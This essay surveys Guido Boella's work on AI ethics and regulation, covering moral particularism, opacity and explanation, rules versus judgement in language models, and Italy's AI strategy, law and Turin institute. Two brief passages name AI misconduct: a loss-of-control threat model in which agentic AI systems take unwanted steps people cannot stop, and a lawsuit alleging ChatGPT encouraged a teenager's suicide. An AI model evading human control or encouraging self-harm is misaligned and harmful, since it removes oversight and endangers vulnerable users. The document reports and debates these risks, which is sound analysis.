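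### An ethics of particulars

Boella's paper for the 2026 conference, "Towards an Ethics Sensitive to Particulars", extends the argument from prediction to morality. In the abstract, which SIpEIA published, he writes that the success of deep learning suggests that ethical reasoning and law "may rely less on universal rules and more on sensitivity to particulars". His examples of universalistic ethics are Kant's theory of duty and utilitarianism. His alternative is the ethics of care, developed by the psychologist Carol Gilligan, which starts from relationships and the needs of the people in them.

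Gilligan's best-known case concerns Heinz, whose wife will die without a drug he cannot afford. Asked whether Heinz should steal it, an eleven-year-old boy, Jake, says yes, because a life is worth more than property. Amy, a girl of the same age, wants to know whether Heinz could talk to the pharmacist or borrow the money, and who would look after his wife if he went to prison. Jake scored higher on the usual scale of moral development. Gilligan thought Amy was answering a different question, about how to keep everyone's needs in view, and answering it well.

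Judging consent at the bedside, which the rule file for the Turin hospital left to people, suits this approach because the same sign of reluctance can mean different things in different patients. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a general version of this point, known as moral particularism, which holds that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count against it in another. For example, fun is usually a reason to do something, but it makes the action worse if the fun lies in tormenting somebody.

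Deep learning adds much less to the case than Boella suggests. Suppose a bank has refused loans to women more often than to men with the same finances. A network trained on the bank's files will predict its decisions very accurately by picking up the prejudice. This accuracy shows that the decisions followed a pattern, not that they were right. An applicant who asks whether her refusal was right wants a reason. A loan decision, unlike a weather forecast, has to be justified to the person it is about.

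A network also handles particulars oddly. It applies the same fixed numbers to every case and is useful only if the patterns it found in old cases hold in new ones, so in effect it treats a person according to their resemblance to other people. Care, in Gilligan's sense, is attention to this particular person, and a nurse who gives it can usually say something about why a patient worries her. Boella acknowledges that deep learning has no genuine empathy, though he notes that language models simulate it increasingly well.

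The comparison with tacit knowledge is also imperfect. An apprentice has to learn a craftsman's skill through practice because nobody can write it down, whereas a neural network's skill is stored in billions of numbers that anyone with the file can copy, even though hardly anyone can interpret them.

Boella opens the abstract by observing that every age has used its leading technology as a metaphor for the mind, from Descartes's automata to the symbolic computer. He presents deep learning as the latest case, and perhaps the most transformative. But the earlier metaphors were all misleading in some way, and he gives no reason to think this one is less so.

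He argues that the Western ideal of universality in law is a cultural construct with roots in Roman and Enlightenment thought, and that Arabic and Eastern traditions have long put more weight on context, relationships and reciprocity. This contrast is too neat. Islamic jurists worked out detailed rules and an explicit theory of how to derive them, and the Legalists of ancient China wanted uniform laws for everyone. In the West, Aristotle wrote that equity must correct the law where its generality leads to error, and English judges have reasoned from particular cases for centuries. General rules also help protect people from prejudice, because a judge free to decide each case on its particulars could treat a defendant worse because of their surname.

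There is also a middle position between exceptionless rules and judgement without rules. The hospital's rule file, for example, already had a default with an exception. W. D. Ross, the British moral philosopher, argued in 1930 that we have several general duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and that we can decide which of them prevails in a given case only by judgement. His view seems to keep most of what is attractive in Boella's proposal, and it leaves people with duties to appeal to when the judgement is bad.

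### What people can ask of an opaque system

Other contributors to the CNR volume accept that many AI systems are opaque but do not draw Boella's conclusion. Giuseppe Primiero, a logician at the University of Milan, asks when people may trust the results of an opaque system, and sets aside the question of what makes a system transparent. In his project BRIO, the user describes the desired behaviour in a separate, transparent model. The software then measures how far the opaque system's results depart from it.

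For example, suppose that a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and that the reference model tolerates a gap of five percentage points. The gap of 20 counts as a violation. The software can then look at smaller groups, such as men and women with similar incomes, to see whether something other than sex accounts for the difference. It can also combine many such tests into a single risk score between 0 and 1. (The loan figures are an illustration.)

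Primiero thus keeps explicit norms but moves them outside the machine, like the road signs in Boella's earlier work. One limit of the method is that somebody has to decide what fair behaviour would look like, which Primiero calls a difficult exercise of ethical and political imagination. Another is that a system may be reliable for some outputs but not others, like a die that gives the right number of fives but too many sixes.

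Fabio Fossa, Giacomo Zanotti and Stefano Canali, of the Politecnico di Milano, argue that autonomy, fairness and the prevention of harm are valuable in themselves, but that explanations are valuable only so far as they serve aims like these, so more explanation is not always better. If a self-driving car alerts its supervisor to every object it misidentifies, including a bicycle it has taken for a car, the supervisor may take the wheel when there is no danger, and taking over is itself risky. In such cases, some opacity might help people act responsibly while reducing their autonomy.

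Their medical example is more awkward for Boella. Researchers decided against using neural networks to sort hospital patients by urgency because such systems had learned spurious associations, and probably others that nobody had spotted. In the well-known version of this case, asthma appeared in the records to lower a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, but only because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The prediction was accurate for the old data, but a hospital that acted on it might have sent such patients home. Boella may be right when he writes that explanations are not necessary for making predictions in complex systems, but somebody who intends to act on a prediction often needs to know what it depends on.

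Fossa, Zanotti and Canali also warn that with very large models, it is hard to give an explanation that is both faithful to the system and easy to understand. A patient, a doctor and an engineer will need different explanations.

European law does not require a complete account of a network's inner workings. Carlo Casonato, Marta Fasan and Marta Tomasi, legal scholars at Trento, distinguish three kinds of transparency in the AI Act. Explainability means people can understand how a system works and why it gave a result. Knowability means they know they are dealing with an AI and what it can do. Traceability means the data and the system's operation are recorded. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for those who use it to interpret its output properly. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that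 affect them and of the main elements of those decisions.

A bank could in principle meet that last requirement without a theory of deep learning. It would have to say that the system's score counted heavily and that the applicant's debts were the main reason for refusal. But the stated reason has to be the real one, and Casonato, Fasan and Tomasi acknowledge that the black-box problem makes these duties hard to fulfil. If Boella is right about interpretability, some systems should not make such decisions, however well they predict. He does not discuss this consequence in the chapter.

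### Rules and judgement in language models

Developers of language models face a practical version of the same choice when they decide whether a model should follow written rules or be trained to have good judgement. Boella does not address this question in the chapter or the abstract, so applying his argument to it is an inference.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to detect, but says they cannot anticipate every situation. It also worries that a model made to follow a rule rigidly may learn the wrong lesson. If a model must always recommend professional help when somebody raises an emotional topic, even when this does the person no good, it may come to care more about protecting itself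 than about the person. Anthropic still keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. It prefers predictability where a single mistake could be catastrophic, and the same reasoning favours the speed limiter over the road sign.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives written instructions a larger role. It ranks them by source, so OpenAI's rules override those of a developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's override the user's. This ranking resembles the norms in Boella's formal work that set out who may make further norms and within what limits. The resemblance is again an inference and is not evidence of influence.

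Learned judgement and explicit rules overlap. Developers train a language model on written principles, which it then applies with whatever judgement it has learned, rather than consulting a rule as the hospital's compliance checker did. The written principles are still useful because outsiders can compare them with what the model does.

Giulia Andrighetto and Luca Tummolini, who also wrote for the CNR volume, connect Boella's early field with language models. They cite a 2006 paper he wrote with van der Torre as an example of the older approach, in which designers gave agents a separate module for reasoning about norms. They credit this tradition with bringing rigour to an informal subject, but say it had to leave out context, change over time, and the possibility that agents learn norms from experience without a programmer's help. They see agents based on language models as a way to recover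 these. In one study they discuss, GPT-4 understood everyday social norms about as well as people do, and in another it made choices in economic games that were often indistinguishable from human ones.

Knowing a norm does not by itself motivate someone to follow it. Andrighetto and Tummolini point out that people comply partly because of what they think others expect of them, and that machines would need to work out these expectations and take them into account. The effect of machines on people also matters. In experiments, people cooperated less when they knew that some of the players were machines, and agreed less about which behaviour deserved punishment. In a study still in preparation when Andrighetto and Tummolini wrote, people saw someone share false content online. They agreed most on the norm when a human punished that person, less when a bot did, and least when nobody did.

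## Who should govern AI: Boella's public views and work for the Italian government

Boella distrusts rigid rules in ethics, but he wants binding ones for the companies that make AI. He explained why in an interview with the Fondazione Giannino Bassetti. The interview is undated but is probably from late 2023 or early 2024. He mentions the mid-2023 world tour by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the foundation introduces Boella as vice-rector for business relations, without the responsibility for AI that he later acquired.

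Boella thinks AI is still too new for fixed rules of ethical conduct, so people have to start from principles. He sees regulation as a matter for politics and society, and says legislators have to agree on it above the national level. He compares AI with the printing press, which led to the first copyright laws, but says the comparison only partly works, because many craftsmen could own a press, whereas AI is moving out of reach even of public research.

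Boella thinks large companies aim to regulate themselves and, in doing so, influence legislators who often know less than they do. Altman promoted generative AI around the world while suggesting that governments treat people like himself as the experts on how to regulate it. Boella calls it dangerous to delegate regulation to big companies just because they know more. He points out that some social networks already use their terms of service to decide what people may publish, regardless of national law. He also cites a review by the research group AlgorithmWatch of 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines, most of which turned out to be "paper tigers". Employees seldom stop their employers either. His one example of a revolt is the 2018 protest by Google staff against supplying AI to the Pentagon.

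Legislators have reason to take technical advice, because engineers understand their systems and legislators are slow, but they can do so without letting the adviser decide. The same facts are the best argument for self-regulation, and Boella concedes part of it when he says that generative AI disrupted the European Union's careful work on its AI law. However, a company's voluntary code usually lacks the outside enforcer that norms had in Boella's early research, so the company can break the code when doing so is profitable.

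Tafani (2025), in *Governi privati e intelligenza artificiale*, supports limits on companies with an argument from John Sherman, the senator behind America's first antitrust law. Sherman held that corporations are created by law and have only the powers the law gives them. A state that limits them is therefore changing something it made, and need not treat their power as natural.

### Licences and open source

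Altman had proposed that governments license AI developers. Boella thinks this sounds sensible but would shut out open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, and who have far less money for lawyers and tests.

The case for licences is that they can prevent harm, whereas a court can award damages only after somebody has been hurt. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be better to find out before its release, much as regulators assess the evidence for a medicine before it goes on sale. Licences also need not apply to everyone. Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that new rules should leave room for small companies, researchers and open-source projects working at a smaller scale.

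That line has since become harder to draw because some open models are no longer small. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that rivalled leading American ones at reasoning. A licensing threshold high enough to spare every open model could miss abilities that licences are supposed to check. A lower threshold would do some of the damage to open source that Boella predicted, though that damage might still be justified. R1's release also supports his insistence on supranational rules, since an Italian or American licensing requirement would not stop a company in China from releasing a model.

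The AI Act falls somewhere in between. Developers of general-purpose models must document them. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need a licence. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model poses systemic risk. All of this depends on the Commission using its powers. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, reports that its director, Federico Faroldi, joined the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in an open letter urging the Commission to use them fully.

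### Does catastrophic risk distract from present harm?

Boella also told the foundation that warnings about a great danger from AI are erasing existing risks from public debate. His main example was a question about whether to develop "nonhuman minds" that might outsmart and replace us. The interview wrongly attributes this question to Elon Musk. It comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Musk was one of its many signatories, as were Bengio and Russell.

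The correction matters because Boella uses the sentence to show how big companies shape public opinion. The letter asked the companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, which was not in their commercial interest. Just before the question about nonhuman minds, it asked whether machines should flood people with propaganda and automate away their jobs. It also said that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a view Boella shares.

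He seems to have kept his suspicion. His University of Turin staff record lists him as an organiser of a session at the Turin book fair in May 2024 called "The billionaires' utopia", which analysed and criticised longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In November 2024 he helped organise another session, on whether the technology economy was heading for utopia or dystopia. The titles suggest a point of view, but the record does not include what he said.

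In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether worrying about an AI catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat and others headlines about its present effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. This counts against Boella's claim as far as the public is concerned. It is weaker evidence about lobbying, where a company might still use a distant danger to draw a legislator's attention away from an immediate one.

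The present harms are serious. Boella mentioned diagnostic systems that learn mostly from the records of white patients, and the question of who is responsible when a doctor disagrees with the machine. He also worried that Italian companies would come to depend on a few American suppliers. Later, in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old American boy who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Other families have brought similar suits. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the boy's death.

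People who worry about loss of control point out that companies now give AI systems long tasks and let them choose the steps. A system may then take steps that nobody wanted. Such steps are harder to notice and stop when the system is more capable, and in the worst case people might never regain control. Nobody could learn from that mistake, so even a modest probability would justify precautions now.

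Boella came close to dismissing such warnings as marketing. Marketing may explain some companies' warnings, but not those of Bengio and Russell, university professors who also signed the letter. They may be wrong about the danger, but finding out requires examining their reasons.

People can also take the danger seriously without trusting the companies. If developers might lose control of their own systems, outsiders have more reason to check what they are doing, which strengthens Boella's case against self-regulation.

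### The strategy committee

Boella joined a committee of experts that the Italian government set up by decree in October 2023 to write a new national AI strategy. AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a press release from the government's digital agency, announced the 13 members on 9 November. Gianluigi Greco, a computer scientist at the University of Calabria and president of AIxIA, coordinated the committee. Other members included Paolo Benanti, who advised Pope Francis on AI, Maria Chiara Carrozza, then president of the National Research Council, and the computer-vision researcher Rita Cucchiara.

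Cucchiara had also worked on the previous plan, but Boella is not in the drafting group thanked in Governo Italiano's *Programma strategico Intelligenza Artificiale 2022-2024* (2021). His CV separately lists him as a member of an expert group for the 2021-2027 national research programme.

By the time the government published the full strategy on 22 July 2024, the committee had a fourteenth member, Antonio Teti. AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) describes the text as support for the government in drafting a national law and policies. The committee could recommend measures, but it could not adopt them. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Italian strategy for artificial intelligence* summarises what it recommended in four areas:

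- **Research:** keep and attract researchers, and develop Italian language models under the supervision of ethics committees.
- **Public administration:** issue guidelines on how offices should buy and use AI, and simplify procedures.
- **Businesses:** finance projects and start-ups, set up joint laboratories with universities, and create local "facilitators" to help companies adopt AI.
- **Training:** teach AI in schools and across university courses, and retrain employees.

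A new Foundation for Artificial Intelligence would carry out and coordinate the strategy, control the facilitators directly, and monitor the results. The obvious weakness is that the foundation would be judging its own work. The committee also wanted a new Italian agency to supervise compliance with the AI Act.

AgID's *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026* is mostly about making Italy more competitive. It says that only 15% of small and medium-sized Italian companies had started an AI pilot project in 2022, and it warns about both the "risk of inaction" and neglecting ethics. It also says that generative AI could raise Italy's GDP "by up to 18.2% annually". That is implausibly high for a growth rate, so it presumably means that yearly output could eventually be 18.2% higher. The figure comes from a study by the consultancy The European House – Ambrosetti and Microsoft,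 which sells generative AI. This is a small example of a large company helping to shape how policymakers see the world, which Boella had complained about.

Other passages are closer to his views. The strategy says Italy should build some of its own technology, because a country that only uses imported AI becomes dependent on it and risks "homogenization and cultural stereotyping". Boella had expressed a similar worry about dependence in the interview, but so had many other people in Europe, and the strategy does not attribute passages to individual members. It also calls for "anthropocentric" AI, the kind of language that SIpEIA had questioned in 2020. There is no record of whether Boella objected.

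Boella had a professional interest in one part of the subject. The strategy describes two public networks that help companies adopt new technology, the competence centres and the European Digital Innovation Hubs. Boella was vice-president of one of the centres and coordinated a hub for health and food businesses. Many members of expert committees have similar interests, and these roles gave him practical knowledge of the companies the strategy was meant to help.

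### SIpEIA's open letter

On 26 November 2023, 17 days after the government presented the committee, SIpEIA joined other scientific bodies in an appeal to the government. The European Union was finishing negotiations on the AI Act, and the dispute was over foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed that month to favour codes of conduct for these models, initially without sanctions.

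The *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi* ("Open letter from the scientific community on regulating generative models") asked Italy to support clear legal rules. Its main argument was economic. If a small company in Turin built a program for sorting job applications on top of a large American model, a law that applied only to the finished program would require the company to guarantee that it was reliable and transparent, even though the company could not inspect or change the underlying model. Rules for the model's developer would put some of the responsibility on the company that can change the model. The letter said that voluntary codes were insufficient because nobody could punish a company for breaking them.

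A critic could answer that strict rules might also lead developers to withhold their models from Europe, leaving the Turin company with nothing to build on. The signatories did not discuss this directly, but they asked for "lean but certain" rules and expected that clear duties would help European industry.

SIpEIA and AIxIA signed as organisations. Boella is not among the individual signatories, who include Bengio, Russell, and two speakers from SIpEIA's first conference, Giovanni Sartor and Piero Poccianti. His seat on the committee would not necessarily have prevented him from signing, because Cucchiara signed in her own name. The letter is consistent with what he told the Fondazione Bassetti about self-regulation, but a society's signature does not commit each member. The letter also treats large and immediate risks together, mentioning "existential risks for democracy, science and work"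 alongside bias and disinformation.

The final AI Act contains binding duties for general-purpose models, including a duty to give information to the companies that build on them. This is much of what the letter's signatories wanted. Many others were pressing for the same thing, including the organisers of a parallel letter to European legislators that Malizia circulated to colleagues, so it isn't possible to say how much difference the Italian appeal made.

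### Law 132/2025 and the new committee

Italy adopted its own AI law, Law 132/2025, on 23 September 2025. It aims to promote correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension" while taking advantage of its opportunities. Parliament gave the supervisory role to two existing bodies, AgID and the National Cybersecurity Agency, rather than to a new agency as the committee had proposed.

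Article 19 of the law also requires a committee of ministers to approve a strategy at least every two years. The Prime Minister's office prepares it in agreement with those two agencies, after consulting the ministers for business, universities and defence. Elected politicians therefore make the final decision on national strategy, as Boella wanted, but the main legal limits on companies come from the European Union.

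The government appointed a committee for the 2026-2028 strategy on 6 May 2026. The decree from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, the Prime Minister's office, lists 13 members, and Boella is not one of them. Little can be inferred from his absence, since only five of the previous committee's 14 members returned: Greco, Benanti, Marco Camisani Calzolari, Giuliano Noci and Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta. Ministries and the Prime Minister's legal department named four of the 13. The members are unpaid and have until 31 January 2027 to finish, although the government can call them back after that.

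The committee may hear from companies, researchers, trade unions and associations, so a society like SIpEIA could be consulted. But official secrecy covers the committee's work, and members have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Some confidentiality helps experts speak frankly, but Boella had said that political decisions about AI should grow out of public debate, and the public cannot debate the committee's advice if it stays secret.

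In June 2026 the government was working on a decree that would, among other things, require authorisation for real-time biometric recognition and limit it to 15 days. The legal scholar Giovanni De Gregorio told Ruffilli (2026), in *Lo Stato deve dotarsi di tecnologie*, that the decree was in line with the AI Act. He also argued that the state needs its own technology and cannot rely only on the market.

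### Turin's AI institute

Turin, Boella's home city, had been trying to get a national AI institute since 2020. The economist Pietro Terna (2021), in *Il Grande Piano senza Grandi imprese*, traces the bid to a newspaper article by Luca Peyron, a priest who directs the Catholic chaplaincy for Turin's universities. In September 2020 the government chose Milan over Turin as Italy's candidate to host part of the European patent court, and Turin got the Istituto Italiano per l'Intelligenza Artificiale (I3A) as compensation.

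Filomena Greco (2020), in *Intelligenza artificiale a Torino «L'industria detterà le priorità»*, reported that Turin would be the centre of a network with at least eight other sites. It would have about 600 researchers and a provisional budget of 80 million euros. Marco Pironti, the city councillor responsible for innovation, said that industry should set the priorities so that the institute would not begin only from what Italian researchers already did well. But Boella's objection to letting companies write the rules might also apply to research. A publicly funded institute that takes its priorities from car makers is unlikely to spend much time on whether the results harm factory workers.

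The institute then almost disappeared from the government's plans. Terna found that a draft of Italy's plan for spending European recovery money had put AI first in a list of fields for new national research centres. The final version of 2021 left AI out, and the government was said to be preparing a separate measure for Turin. In November 2021 Beppe (2021), a contributor to a Turin mailing list, complained in *Programma strategico Ai in Italia* that the institute had become a vague aim to build a "hub and spoke" network. It was no longer clear whether there would be a real research institution.

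Turin eventually got the AI4I foundation. Under its statute, its official name is the Italian Centre for Automotive Research, and it may call itself "AI4Industry" only in promotional material. A 2021 law provided for the centre, and the statute requires it to apply AI to manufacturing, especially in the car and aerospace industries. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, Turin* reported in 2024 that it had a budget of 20 million euros and a chairman, Fabio Pammolli, but still no director. The budget was a quarter of the sum mentioned in 2020, though the two figures may not cover the same number of years.

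Industry did not get formal control of AI4I. Three ministries founded it, and each nominates a member of its supervisory board. The chairman may not hold an executive post in a car or aerospace company. Businesses that contribute money can propose members of the scientific committee, but their contribution gives them no right to the research results. The foundation must spend most of its state funding on research programmes open to outside scientists, so it could not simply be a smaller I3A with its own staff.

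The AI4I foundation was active by July 2026. It announced a programme with the employers' association Confindustria Moda and the Politecnico di Torino to bring AI into the fashion industry's supply chain, and described its work helping small businesses start using AI. This work is useful and extends beyond the car and aircraft industries, but it is some way from the national research institute of 600 scientists that Turin expected.

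Boella has no documented part in the bid or in the creation of AI4I. Terna credits Peyron, and Filomena Greco's long article on the city's AI scene does not mention Boella. The "Boella Institute" in Il Sole 24 Ore's report is a separate organisation, named after Mario Boella. Under its statute, AI4I must work with competence centres and digital innovation hubs. Guido Boella held posts in both networks, so he may have dealt with AI4I through those posts.
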